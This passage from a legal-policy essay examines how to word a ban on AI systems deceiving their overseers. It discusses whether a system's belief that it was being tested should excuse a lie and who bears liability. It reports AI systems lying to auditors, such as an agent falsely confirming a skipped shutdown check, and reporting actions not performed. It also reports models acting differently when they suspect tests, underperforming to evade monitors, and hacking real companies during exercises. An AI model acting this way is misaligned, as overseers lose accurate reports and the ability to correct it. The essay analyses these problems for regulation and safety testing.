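| Given without a test belief | 950 | 500 |
| Of these, indicator positive | 95 | 50 |
| Chance that a positive result reflects a true test belief | 40 of 135, or 30% | 400 of 450, or 89% |

The same evidence would justify rejecting the defence in the first column and accepting it in the second. The base rate must be above about 11% for a positive result from this indicator to make test belief more likely than not. Nobody has measured the true base rate, and the rates of voiced test belief in other settings vary too widely to provide an estimate. A developer would argue for a rate based on audits that resemble safety tests, while a regulator would prefer one based on ordinary use.

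A second positive indicator with the same accuracy would raise the 30% to 77% if it were independent of the first. But the four kinds of evidence are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the agent can still see its original reasoning when an investigator asks it about the auditor, it may only restate that reasoning in other words.

The false-positive rate might also rise once a belief defence exists. If a model came to write "this may be a test" out of habit, and the rate rose from 10% to 40%, the chance that a model with a positive result really held the belief would be only 67% at the higher base rate and under 10% at the lower one. Developers could cause this unintentionally, for example by training new models on the reasoning of older ones that often suspected tests.

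### Who should have to prove it

Courts have long had to decide what people knew without direct access to their thoughts. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court treated criminal intent as a basic requirement but accepted that juries ordinarily infer it from the circumstances. Similarly, a defendant in a false-statement prosecution seldom admits that she knew her statement was false or where it would go, so prosecutors rely on what she had read, what she stood to gain and whether she tried to hide anything.

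Yermian denied knowing that his false answers would reach a federal agency. But the form he filled in had the words "Department of Defense" on its first page, and he had signed a certification warning that false statements could lead to federal prosecution. He said he had not read the form carefully. Ashton observes that in criminal trials generally, a denial of foresight becomes harder to believe as the consequence becomes more obvious.

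An adjudicator could examine the agent's circumstances in much the same way, asking whether the operator had told it to expect an audit, whether the auditor's message came through the regulator's usual channel, and whether the agent had treated earlier messages from that channel as real. But such inferences depend on shared common sense, and Ashton warns that people who are good at judging what another person should have known may not be able to do the same for an algorithm. Evidence that would convict a person might therefore leave real doubt about what a model believed. Mythos 5, for example, took the current year as proof that its surroundings were staged, which few people would do.

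Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts also treat deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge. Under the US Model Penal Code, as Gervais and Nay quote it, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. An agent that thought the auditor was very likely real, and did not use an easy way to confirm it, would therefore have no excuse. An agent that had convinced itself on bad grounds that the auditor was fake would still have an excuse, because this rule protects an actual belief even when it is unreasonable.

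Circumstances will not settle every case, so the drafter has to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal prosecution, the state usually has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If a regulator had to disprove to that standard that the system believed it was being tested, even the 30% chance in the first column of the table would be enough for the developer to win. But the penalty here would normally be a fine on a company, and for such fines legislators often require a party to show only that its account is more likely than not.

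Under that lower standard, the defence would fail in the column of the table with a 30% chance of true belief and succeed in the column with 89%, whoever had the burden of proof. The burden matters when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced.

The best argument for making the developer prove that its system believed it was being tested is that the developer controls what evidence is kept. It stores the system's stated reasoning and decides whether to keep the model version and who can run it again. If the regulator had to disprove the belief, a developer could improve its chances by keeping worse records. Gervais and Nay similarly suggest that courts may draw adverse inferences when defendants control a system's deployment but can't explain its behaviour.

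The main objection is that this could make the defence useless. Gervais and Nay themselves regard opacity as a lasting feature of how developers build these systems, so a company might keep every record and still be unable to prove what its system believed. A compromise would require the developer to produce the reasoning the system stated when it answered and to give an independent evaluator access to the original model. If the developer did both, the regulator would have to show that the system probably did not believe it was being tested. This would help careful developers when the evidence is evenly balanced, but it would also allow the burden to shift to the regulator because of remarks about tests that a model makes habitually.

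It seems better to leave the burden of proof on the developer throughout and keep the standard at more likely than not. Some developers would then lose even though their systems had sincerely mistaken a real overseer for a fake one. But developers can choose which records to keep, and an overseer who received a false answer can't recover evidence that nobody saved. The developer of the agent that skipped the shutdown check could not rely on the words "probably staged" alone. It would also need reruns in which the agent, given proof that the auditor was real, told her that it had skipped the check.

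## What each wording does to safety testing

A developer that wants fewer breach findings can train its systems to make fewer false statements. Belief-sensitive wording gives it another option, which is to train them to suspect tests more often, because a false statement isn't a breach if the system believed it was in a test. Suppose that a developer's systems make 1,000 false statements to real overseers in a year, and that an adjudicator can tell perfectly which ones the systems made while believing they were in a test. If that was 20% of them, 800 are breaches. At 50% the number of breaches falls to 500, and at 100% it falls to zero, although the systems misled just as many overseers in the same way.

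Under strict wording the count is 1,000 in each case, and only more honest answers can reduce it.

No ban of this kind appears to be in force, so nobody has observed how developers respond to either wording. The entries in the table are predictions about what each wording would reward.

| What the developer controls | Strict wording | Belief-sensitive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Check whether honesty survives suspicion, but avoid staged tests if lies in them count | Make tests resemble real audits, and let real audits go on resembling tests |
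| Training | Reward true answers whatever the system suspects | Leave suspicion alone, or reinforce it |
| Instructions to systems | Tell the truth even if this looks like a test | Some of your conversations are tests |
| Publications | Few failures from staged tests, if those count as breaches | Detailed accounts of tests, which later models may read in training |

A developer could in good faith do what the last column describes. Telling a system that it may be in a test looks like a safety measure, since many systems behave better when they suspect they are being tested, but it can also change what the system believes about real conversations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B trained to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. In conversations with real users, the sign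 appeared in 14.8% of answers, rising to 62.1% when the instructions described the conversation as an evaluation.

Ordinary training can also increase a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 and found that, after its final stage of reinforcement learning, its outputs much more often expressed a belief that it was being tested. If a ban allowed a belief defence, a developer would have less reason to reverse such a change.

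### The comparison with defeat devices

Vehicle emissions regulators have dealt for decades with products that behave differently in tests. A defeat device is a part or program that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the official test. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test and switched the engine to a cleaner setting. Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* that an independent study of on-road emissions exposed the difference before the US regulator acted in 2015.

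US rules define defeat devices by their effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a device counts if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. One exception covers conditions that the official test already includes. For heavy vehicles, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2000) lets the regulator test in ordinary driving conditions. If the regulator investigates a design, the manufacturer must show that the design complies and explain how it works during and outside the test.

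An English court has read the EU's ban more narrowly. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) summarises its July ruling on claims by about 1.6 million people. Under the ruling, a defeat device must sense the test and operate with the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it, so weaker performance on the road is not enough. The court rejected most of the allegations, but said a different reading would have caught more devices, including some in the cars of every lead manufacturer. Leigh Day, which represents many of the claimants, says the judge departed from established EU case law.

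On the English reading, a device is unlawful partly because it detects the test, whereas belief-sensitive wording excuses an AI system because it believed it was being tested.

Ferrara applies the idea to AI in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The definition has three conditions: some feature of the input must distinguish tests from real use, the system's behaviour must change with that feature without the system or its operator disclosing this, and the change must improve the result on the test's stated criterion. It does not require intent, and it covers both engineered devices and those that emerged in training. Ferrara's engineered example is Meta's entry for a public leaderboard in April 2025, an experimental version of Llama-4 Maverick that differed from the model Meta released. Ferrara classes 19 of the preprint's 30 documented cases as emergent.

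The agent that lied about the shutdown check would probably not meet this definition of a defeat device. If the criterion is honesty, a defeat device has to make a system look more honest in tests than it is in real use, but this agent lied because it thought it was in a test.

The comparison with cars fails at the same point. If a Volkswagen's software had mistaken a road for the laboratory, the car would have polluted less and the mistake would have done no harm, whereas an AI system that mistakes a real audit for a game may lie. Suspecting a test also doesn't always change a system's behaviour in the same way. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that when the model Qwen3-32B suspected a test, the kind of test it suspected, of its abilities or of its safety, predicted whether it complied with requests.

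The two rules also protect different things. Both sides in the English case agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's emission limits on the road, so the ban in that case mainly kept the test meaningful. A ban on deceiving overseers applies in real use from the start, and a test only supplies evidence about whether the system obeys the ban there.

Emergent devices are even harder to fit into the comparison, because no engineer installed them. Ferrara favours strict liability for engineered devices but leaves open who is at fault for emergent ones.

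A regulator could still use the methods by questioning deployed systems through ordinary accounts, much as the US rule allows tests in ordinary driving. Ferrara suggests changing one cue at a time, such as who seems to be asking or whether anyone seems to be monitoring, to find which ones change the system's behaviour. This needs no access to the model's internals, but Ferrara has not yet tested it.

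### Training systems to be honest whatever they suspect

Strict wording gives developers a reason to train agents to tell auditors the truth even when an audit looks staged, because suspecting a test is no defence. If the training works, honesty tests become more informative, because the system's honesty no longer depends on whether it noticed the test.

A developer can test whether suspicion changes an agent's answers by asking the same questions with different cues. In an invented example, an agent admits to skipping a check in 97 of 100 runs when the auditor seems real, in 96 when the audit looks like a test of honesty, and in 60 when it looks like a puzzle. A tester who ran only the first two versions would conclude that suspicion made no difference. The third is worth running because Gemini misbehaved in situations that looked like puzzles.

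The training might also fail in ways ordinary tests would miss. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight, in models that seldom mention tests in their reasoning.

A developer that noticed that lies often followed remarks about tests might also take the shortcut of training the remarks away and leaving the suspicion in place. The researchers who taught Qwen the section sign deliberately did this by training it on reasoning with such remarks removed. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, the original model's reasoning recognised a test question in 34.5% of the sampled answers. After training, the figure was 17.0%, yet the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers. None of the three families of methods the researchers then tried for reading the model's internal activations could reliably predict which answers would carry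 the sign.

Commercial models may be moving the same way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, though the figures do not show why.

Strict wording ignores what a system believed, so it does not itself reward a system for hiding its suspicion that it is being tested. If an agent is honest whatever it suspects, hidden suspicion does little damage to tests of honesty. It would do more damage to other tests, such as those for sabotage, where evaluators use voiced suspicion to decide which results to discount. Duan and colleagues warn that penalising unwanted reasoning often teaches models to conceal what they intend. They recommend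 that developers measure whether monitors still catch deception after such training. A drafter could require that measurement from any developer that cites its training as evidence of compliance.

Belief-sensitive wording has the advantage of giving developers a reason to keep a system's reasoning readable, since they may need to prove what the system suspected. But it also gives them a reason to want more suspicion in that reasoning than the system's situation justifies.

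### A register of tests

Read literally, the strict clause also covers lies told in staged tests. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 staged audits and its model lies in 3% of them. The developer has 60 breaches, while a competitor that ran no staged audits has none. Protected self-reporting would reduce the penalties but leave the 60 findings on record. Legal caution alone would probably lead developers to run fewer staged tests, or tests so easy that their models are unlikely to fail them.

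A context exception removes those breaches but creates a problem of proof, because a developer whose agent has lied to a real auditor could claim that the conversation was an exercise.

A register would make that claim hard to sustain. Before each test, or each batch of automated tests, the developer would file an entry with a regulator or another independent body. The entry would describe the fictional overseer and the invented facts, give the start and end times, and name the people who know the situation is staged. If a lie came to light later, the adjudicator would apply the exception only if an earlier entry covered it. Regulators that want to test a system without warning its developer could file their own entries.

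The entries would have to stay secret at first, because an agent that could read them would know whether it was being tested. To limit leaks, a developer could file only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry that reveals nothing about its contents, and produce the entry if a dispute arose. Publishing old entries also carries a risk. Duan and colleagues point out that detailed descriptions of evaluations let outsiders check the work but may help later models learn to evade the tests. They want developers to keep such information out of training data.

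Developers could abuse a register, most crudely with a blanket entry such as "all conversations about audits in October", which would classify every real audit that month as an exercise. The body that keeps the register should reject entries that don't specify the invented facts, and no entry should cover an overseer who did not know about it.

Fingerprints would let a developer file hundreds of conflicting entries and later produce whichever one fitted the lie. To prevent this, the register would record the number of filings, and an inspector would eventually see all of them. The inspector should also see all the test results, because otherwise a developer could run 50 tests and publish only the one that went well.

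A register can also be wrong without anyone abusing it. Anthropic would presumably have registered its hacking exercises as closed simulations, and the models would still have broken into real companies. An entry should therefore prove only that the developer planned a test with certain invented facts, and the exception should still depend on who knew those facts were invented.

### Better tests make the defence more plausible

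Recent work on making tests realistic could also make it easier to defend an AI system's mistaken belief that it was being tested. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two techniques on Petri. Petri is an automated auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the users and software while another model is tested in it.

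The first technique improves the scenario step by step. The auditing model drafts four candidates for each move. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the auditing model revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. To measure the result, the researchers showed a copy of the model under test an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

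| Model tested | Chose the ordinary audit | Chose the refined audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The second technique places the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code. In coding scenarios, this raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. The other models gained at most three percentage points, and the technique did not make any model mention tests less often. Combining the two techniques gave the most realistic coding audits for every model.

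Refinement takes more computing power, and the audits drifted from what the testers meant to examine, especially with GPT-5.5. When the researchers used similar computing power for longer audits instead, they found more misconduct but in less realistic scenarios. The realistic audits revealed faults that had less opportunity to appear in the ordinary ones. In long tasks, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not performed and skipped steps that required approval, similar to what the agent did with the shutdown check.

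Other researchers build tests from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a method that replays a real session and adds a test question at the end. OpenAI's simulated deployments also continue real conversations.

Suppose staged audits become indistinguishable from real ones, and an agent meets 900 staged audits for every 100 real ones. The agent should then give each audit, including the real ones, a 90% chance of being staged. Requiring the belief to be reasonable would not rule out the defence, because the agent would have good reason to believe that any given audit was staged. The developer also controls the ratio, so running more tests would strengthen its defence. That should concern any drafter who wants developers to test more.

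In most of the comparisons, today's models could still tell the refined audits from real sessions. However, the real sessions were ordinary chats and coding work, so the results don't show how well a model would recognise a real audit.

The reply to the argument from perfect tests is that if a system lies when there is a 90% chance of a test, there is still a 10% chance that it misleads a real overseer. A true answer usually does no harm if the audit is fake, so even a small chance that it is real should be enough to require one. This supports excusing only a system that did not treat a real overseer as a serious possibility, however lifelike its earlier tests had been.

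### When testers change what the system believes

Testers can also alter the system so that it does not suspect a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion so often that the results were unreliable.

Duan and colleagues recommend that developers first test whether a model is capable of gaming evaluations. If it is, they recommend monitoring its reasoning for signs that it believes it is being tested, and suppressing that belief during safety tests by steering the model's activations. In one study they cite, steering reduced behaviour that depended on recognising a test from 33% to 10%. Researchers needed only 16 pairs of prompts to build the intervention, and Anthropic has reported using the technique before releasing models. Duan and colleagues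 acknowledge that steering may stop working as models improve. Monitoring is also imperfect. In one study, models that knew about a monitor evaded it 16% to 36% of the time when underperforming on purpose.

A more basic problem is that suppressing a model's belief that it is being tested may change more than that belief. In each of several models, Feng and colleagues identified 5,000 units linked to voiced suspicion and held them at their usual values. Rates of voiced suspicion had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, and they fell to 1.4% or less. But QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it had voiced no suspicion. The disappearance of written remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from a direct overlap between the units involved in suspicion and those involved in refusing. A model under suppression can therefore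 look less safe than it would be in real use.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that side effects tend to grow with steering strength. But suppression does not always make a model look worse. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), it did not increase measured self-preservation in either model tested.

Belief-sensitive wording without a context exception would punish testers for following Duan and colleagues' advice. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies in staged tests, and the rates of 33% before steering and 10% after it are the shares of those lies it tells while believing it is being tested. The clause would excuse 330 lies and count 670 as breaches before steering, then excuse 100 and count 900 after it, so the developer would have 230 more breaches because it had tested more carefully.

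If strict wording covered tests at all, the count would be 1,000 both times, so steering would not change the total by changing what the model believes. Steering could still change the total if, as a side effect, it weakened whatever had kept the model from lying. With a context exception, neither wording would count these lies if the readers knew the staged facts.

A developer could also steer a deployed system towards suspicion, or instruct it to assume that auditors are fictional. The belief-sensitive clause, as written, would excuse the resulting lies. A drafter can fix this with a provision, unnecessary under strict wording, that removes the excuse when the developer caused the belief. The provision works for instructions and steering, which leave records, but is much harder to apply to training, because in some sense all of a model's beliefs come from training.

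Lies that a model tells while testers suppress its suspicion of being tested still need careful interpretation, even where they are not breaches. If a regulator requires developers to fix or report faults that staged tests reveal, testers should repeat the test once without steering and once with a random intervention of similar size, as Feng and colleagues did. If the model lies in neither repeat, then either its suspicion was keeping it honest or the steering directly damaged its honesty. The developer would have to find out which before predicting how the model will treat a real auditor.

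## When the developer is to blame for its system's false statement

Whether a system's statement crossed the red line is a separate question from whether its developer was at fault. A developer can register its tests, repeat them and train its agents to be honest, and an agent may still tell an auditor that a check passed when nobody ran it. Another developer can do none of this and, by luck, have no agent make a false statement. Both wordings tend to merge the two questions, because they penalise the company but describe only what the system stated and, in the belief-sensitive version, what it believed.

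### Four developers and one false answer

Imagine four cases involving the agent with the shutdown check, each with a different developer. In every case, the auditor is real and the agent knows that it skipped the check.

In two of the cases, the agent sincerely thinks the audit is staged. In one, the developer had taken every reasonable precaution: it gave the agent a way to confirm an auditor's identity, told the agent to treat every auditor as real, and tested it with audits that looked fake. The agent still mistook an oddly formatted message for a test. In the other, the developer copied the agent's instructions from a test environment and forgot to delete a line stating that all auditors are simulated.

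In the remaining two cases, the agent recognises that the auditor is real and lies to get the release approved. One developer had tested thoroughly for such lies and found none. The other had seen the same lie in its own tests a month earlier and deployed the agent anyway.

The table assumes that every breach finding leads to a penalty. The last column shows a rule that penalises a developer only for carelessness.

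| What the agent believed | Developer | Strict wording | Belief-sensitive wording | Carelessness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit was staged | Careful | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Audit was staged | Careless (forgotten test instruction) | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| Auditor was real | Careful | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty |
| Auditor was real | Careless (ignored test results) | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

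Strict wording penalises both careful developers. Belief-sensitive wording also gets two cases wrong, and its errors are harder to justify. It excuses the company whose forgotten instruction caused the false answer and penalises a company that tested properly. A drafter could deny the belief defence to a developer that caused its system's mistake, but the careful developer whose agent lied knowingly would still be penalised.

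Criminal law has long dealt with people who do harm through someone else's sincere mistake. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the old English case of *Saunders & Archer*, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, who had known nothing about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and her innocence did not excuse her husband.

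A developer that deliberately tells its agent that auditors are fictional is in much the same position as the husband, and the agent's sincerity should not excuse the developer either. But the husband meant to poison someone, whereas the developer that forgot to delete an instruction did not mean to deceive anyone. The comparison therefore covers only deliberate deception, and another rule would have to cover carelessness.

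### The case for responsibility without fault

The developer chooses the agent's training, instructions and tests, and decides whether the agent should answer auditors at all. The developer also saves money by using an agent instead of a team of engineers, while other people bear much of the danger if the shutdown command fails.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful. Weil thinks negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is too narrow a test. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving a large car. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests on its agent, but not whether the developer should have trusted an agent with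 shutdown checks.

Weil adds that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so even best practice may not be good enough, and that developers know better than regulators what might work. An invented example shows why this knowledge matters. A developer's agents give auditors ten false answers a year, and each can bring a $100,000 penalty. A better way of confirming auditors' identities would cost $200,000 a year and prevent three of those false answers.

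Under strict responsibility, the improvement would save the developer $300,000 in penalties, so the developer pays for it. Under a carelessness rule, the developer has that incentive only if the regulator knows enough to expect a careful company to make the improvement. If the agents gave those three answers because they thought they were being tested, a belief defence would already have removed the $300,000 in penalties, so the improvement would save the developer nothing.

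Some officials are also impatient with the idea that a system's independence excuses the company that made it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's task force on AI, said of products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He made the remark in an interview, so it does not set a legal standard, and it concerned hacking rather than false statements.

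### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

Courts have resisted punishing people without fault, particularly in criminal cases. Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, let rooms in an English farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed the conviction. The judges presumed that Parliament does not intend to make criminals of blameless people unless it makes that intention clear.

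In *Morissette v. United States*, the defendant had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them. He said he had thought they were abandoned. The trial judge rejected this defence, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A developer's case would differ from Morissette's because the mistake would be its system's rather than its own.

The Supreme Court also accepted that legislatures can dispense with fault for what it called public welfare offences, such as selling impure food. It observed that the penalties for these are usually small, that a conviction does little damage to the defendant's reputation, and that the defendant could usually have prevented the offence by taking reasonable care. A ban on deceiving overseers fits this description badly. A fine might be small for a large AI company, but crossing a red line is supposed to carry a stigma, and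 developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will not cross one.

A supporter of strict responsibility can reply that a developer unable to prevent the lie can still keep its agent away from audits. Weil thinks holding a model back may be the responsible course until safety techniques improve. Sweet could also have avoided her conviction by never renting out the farmhouse, but that seems too much to ask of a landlord. It is easier to ask an AI developer to hold back its agent, because the danger is greater and an engineer can run the shutdown check instead.

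Much of the unfairness disappears if a finding of breach carries no automatic penalty. Establishing that Sweet's tenants smoked cannabis did not require finding her guilty. Similarly, a regulator can record that an agent gave a false answer to a real auditor, and require the developer to correct it, before anyone decides whether the developer deserves a fine.

The case for strict liability is weaker still when an agent misleads only its own developer and puts nobody else at risk. A fine would then punish the overseer the ban is meant to protect. The developer may also be the only one that knows about the lie, so the prospect of a fine gives it a reason to keep quiet.

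### What carelessness would mean

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for civil claims against developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. Negligence covers risks that product liability might miss, including risks from systems a company uses only internally. It also takes account of benefits to outsiders. A developer that must pay for every harm but doesn't collect all of the benefits may withhold a useful system.

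Under a ban on deceiving overseers, the easiest way for a developer to avoid false answers may be to stop its agents from answering auditors at all. If agents refer every question to the legal department, there will be fewer breaches, but overseers will also learn less.

Existing negligence law would do little for a misled auditor. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a customer. The developer would probably not be liable, because negligence law seldom requires people to take care not to cause purely financial losses. The auditor may not have lost any money, so a drafter has to write the developer's duty into the rule itself.

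One of Ramakrishnan's two suggestions for filling the gap is that courts could require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if the agents were legal persons. In the shutdown check example, this could bring back the belief defence. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and a person who sincerely thought she was speaking lines to an actor would not have that intent. The forgotten instruction might therefore protect the company again.

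The other suggestion is to require developers to take care that their models meet the clear safety expectations of consumers and third parties. This suggestion suits the ban better because an auditor can reasonably expect a true answer about a shutdown check, whatever the agent believes about her.

Proving carelessness remains a problem because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own precautions. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took care, and nobody would need to establish what the agent believed. Both careful developers in the table could then produce their test results, and the developer that forgot the instruction would have to explain why it was there.

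A developer might say it could not have foreseen that odd formatting would make its agent suspect a test. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that companies should not escape responsibility because a harm came about in a novel or obscure way. That seems right here, since researchers have published a good deal of evidence that models mistake ordinary requests for evaluations. A developer can therefore foresee this kind of error even if it cannot predict what will trigger it.

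Industry custom could protect developers more effectively. Krook points out that under English law a professional is generally not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of her peers accepts and that stands up to logical scrutiny. If no developer gave its agents a way to confirm who an auditor was, each could cite the others' practice in its defence. A regulator can prevent this by publishing its own minimum precautions.

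A company can also be careless even when no single employee seems to be at fault. For example, the testers who saw an agent lie may never have spoken to the team that released it. Krook describes an Australian doctrine, systems intentionality, under which a company's policies and practices can reveal its state of mind even if no individual intended the result. An adjudicator could use it to treat the lack of communication between the testers and the release team as the company's own recklessness.

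In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also use a system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. They treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They do not want to give AI systems legal personhood.

In the case of the forgotten instruction, these indicators conflict. The agent did not seem to aim to mislead a real person or to predict that it would, which favours the developer. But its safety architecture contained a false statement about auditors, which counts heavily against the developer. The safety architecture should have the most weight in deciding who pays, because the developer built it. If the agent's aim and prediction had equal weight, the agent's mistake would again excuse the developer.

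Any rule based on carelessness also has to deal with developers that avoid finding out whether their systems lie. A developer that saw its agent lie in a test looks worse than one that never ran the test, although the second took less care. Ramakrishnan warns that liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must make sure they do so. A drafter can help by counting a failure to test as carelessness in itself.

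### Whether to keep strict penalties for the worst cases

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for all harms caused by AI. Henderson argues that AI activities differ in risk, since a treadmill that uses AI does not pose the same risk as a demolition robot, and that negligence and product liability have long coped with new technology. Henderson also argues that no current theory of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, could justify a strict liability regime for AI alone.

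This objection to a strict ban on deceiving overseers is weaker than it first appears, because the ban covers only one kind of conduct and Henderson accepts that specific legislation is the right tool where an AI activity could cause a catastrophe. But the comparison between the treadmill and the robot is a reason not to treat a false report about tidying up code like a false report about a shutdown command.

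Krook goes further than Henderson and proposes strict criminal offences for developers whose agents create systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to a society, its economy or its infrastructure. Krook models these offences on chemical pollution law, which can hold a company responsible for a leak without proof of intent or negligence. Krook expects them to encourage vigilance, but concedes that people can still get round developers' safeguards after more than twenty years of research on attacks against AI systems, and that researchers are arguably already trying to reach the standard a strict offence would demand.

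A developer can stop its agent from making false statements only by withdrawing it, whereas a chemical company can measure what flows out of its pipes and close a valve. Strict penalties therefore make most sense where it is reasonable to demand withdrawal, as it is for an agent that certifies shutdown checks on powerful models. Even then, one false answer would seldom be a systemic risk by itself, so most breaches would fall outside Krook's offences and under ordinary rules about care.

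In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) still argues for changes that would make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct. But the two camps disagree less about this ban than about liability in general. Weil's reasons for strict liability are strongest where a mistake could be catastrophic, and Henderson would allow special legislation in those cases.

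### When several parties cause the mistake

In all four cases, a single company built the agent, wrote its instructions and ran it. Often, though, several parties will have contributed to a false answer, just as Anthropic and its testing partner both contributed to the misunderstanding behind the 2026 intrusions. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a proposal by the communication scholar Martin Hilbert to trace responsibility through five layers of human choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the care people take after release. Hilbert holds that a company remains responsible for known kinds of failure even if it could not predict the particular output.

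Suppose an outside evaluator tells an agent that everyone it meets in an exercise is simulated, then mistakenly connects it to a real regulator's channel. The agent gives the regulator a false answer. If only the developer can be penalised, it is penalised for the evaluator's error under strict wording, and nobody is penalised under a belief defence. Neither model clause imposes a duty on the evaluator. A drafter should give evaluators a duty to keep exercises away from real overseers, and leave the developer responsible for checking the connection whenever it has the chance.

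A customer might also supply the fictional frame, for example by running an agent inside a story about a spaceship to make its reports livelier. The agent could then, in character, falsely tell a real evaluator that a safety test went well. The developer may argue that the customer's instructions broke the chain of causation between its own work and the false answer. Krook would allow this argument only when someone made a sophisticated attempt to get round the developer's safeguards, because otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and blame its users.

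Most of the blame lies with the developer, because a story is not a sophisticated attack and the developer should have trained the agent to drop it when an overseer asks a question. But if the customer invented the story to fool the evaluator, most of the blame lies with the customer, who was using the agent as the husband used his wife.

Sometimes a second company adapts and deploys the developer's model. If the developer supplied a way to confirm auditors' identities and the second company switched it off to save money, the second company was careless. The developer might have been careless too, for example if it never explained what the feature was for. The second company holds the instructions and transcripts, while the developer holds the model, so each should have to prove what its own records would show. Otherwise, one could lose because the other kept no records.

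Mukherjee and Chang propose a causal graph to apportion blame among developers, companies that fine-tune a model, deployers and users. Reruns could supply some of the numbers, but they bear only on factual causation, which International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) explains as whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the conduct. Lawyers distinguish this from legal causation, which concerns whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

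In a hypothetical example, an agent gives a false answer in 60 of 100 reruns. An evaluator had wrongly labelled the auditor as simulated, and a deployer had switched off the identity check. An investigator corrects each fault separately, then both together.

| Change to the original set-up | False answers in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Correct the evaluator's label | 20 |
| Restore the deployer's identity check | 15 |
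| Make both corrections | 5 |

Correcting the label alone prevents 40 false answers, and restoring the identity check alone prevents 45. Together they prevent only 55, because many of the answers would be prevented by either correction. One way to divide the 55 is to average over the order of the corrections. The label accounts for 40 if corrected first and 10 if corrected second, an average of 25. The identity check accounts for 45 if restored first and 15 if restored second, an average of 30.

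These shares measure causation, not blame. If the deployer had switched off the check on purpose and the evaluator had made a typing error, an adjudicator could reasonably put far more than 30/55 of the penalty on the deployer.

Without rules for shared causation, everyone involved may escape liability. Krook considers five ways an AI agent might commit a crime, with four possible defendants in each, and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes. Ten depend on what the defendant knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the defendant is not liable. The count somewhat overstates the gap in liability, since five of the 20 outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which current law can't punish.

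### When a state answers for a private developer

The parties to an international ban would be states, but most developers are private companies. The Partnership on AI points out that international law does not bind such companies directly. If a company's AI agent lies to an international inspector, the other states will want to know whether the company's home state has broken the agreement.

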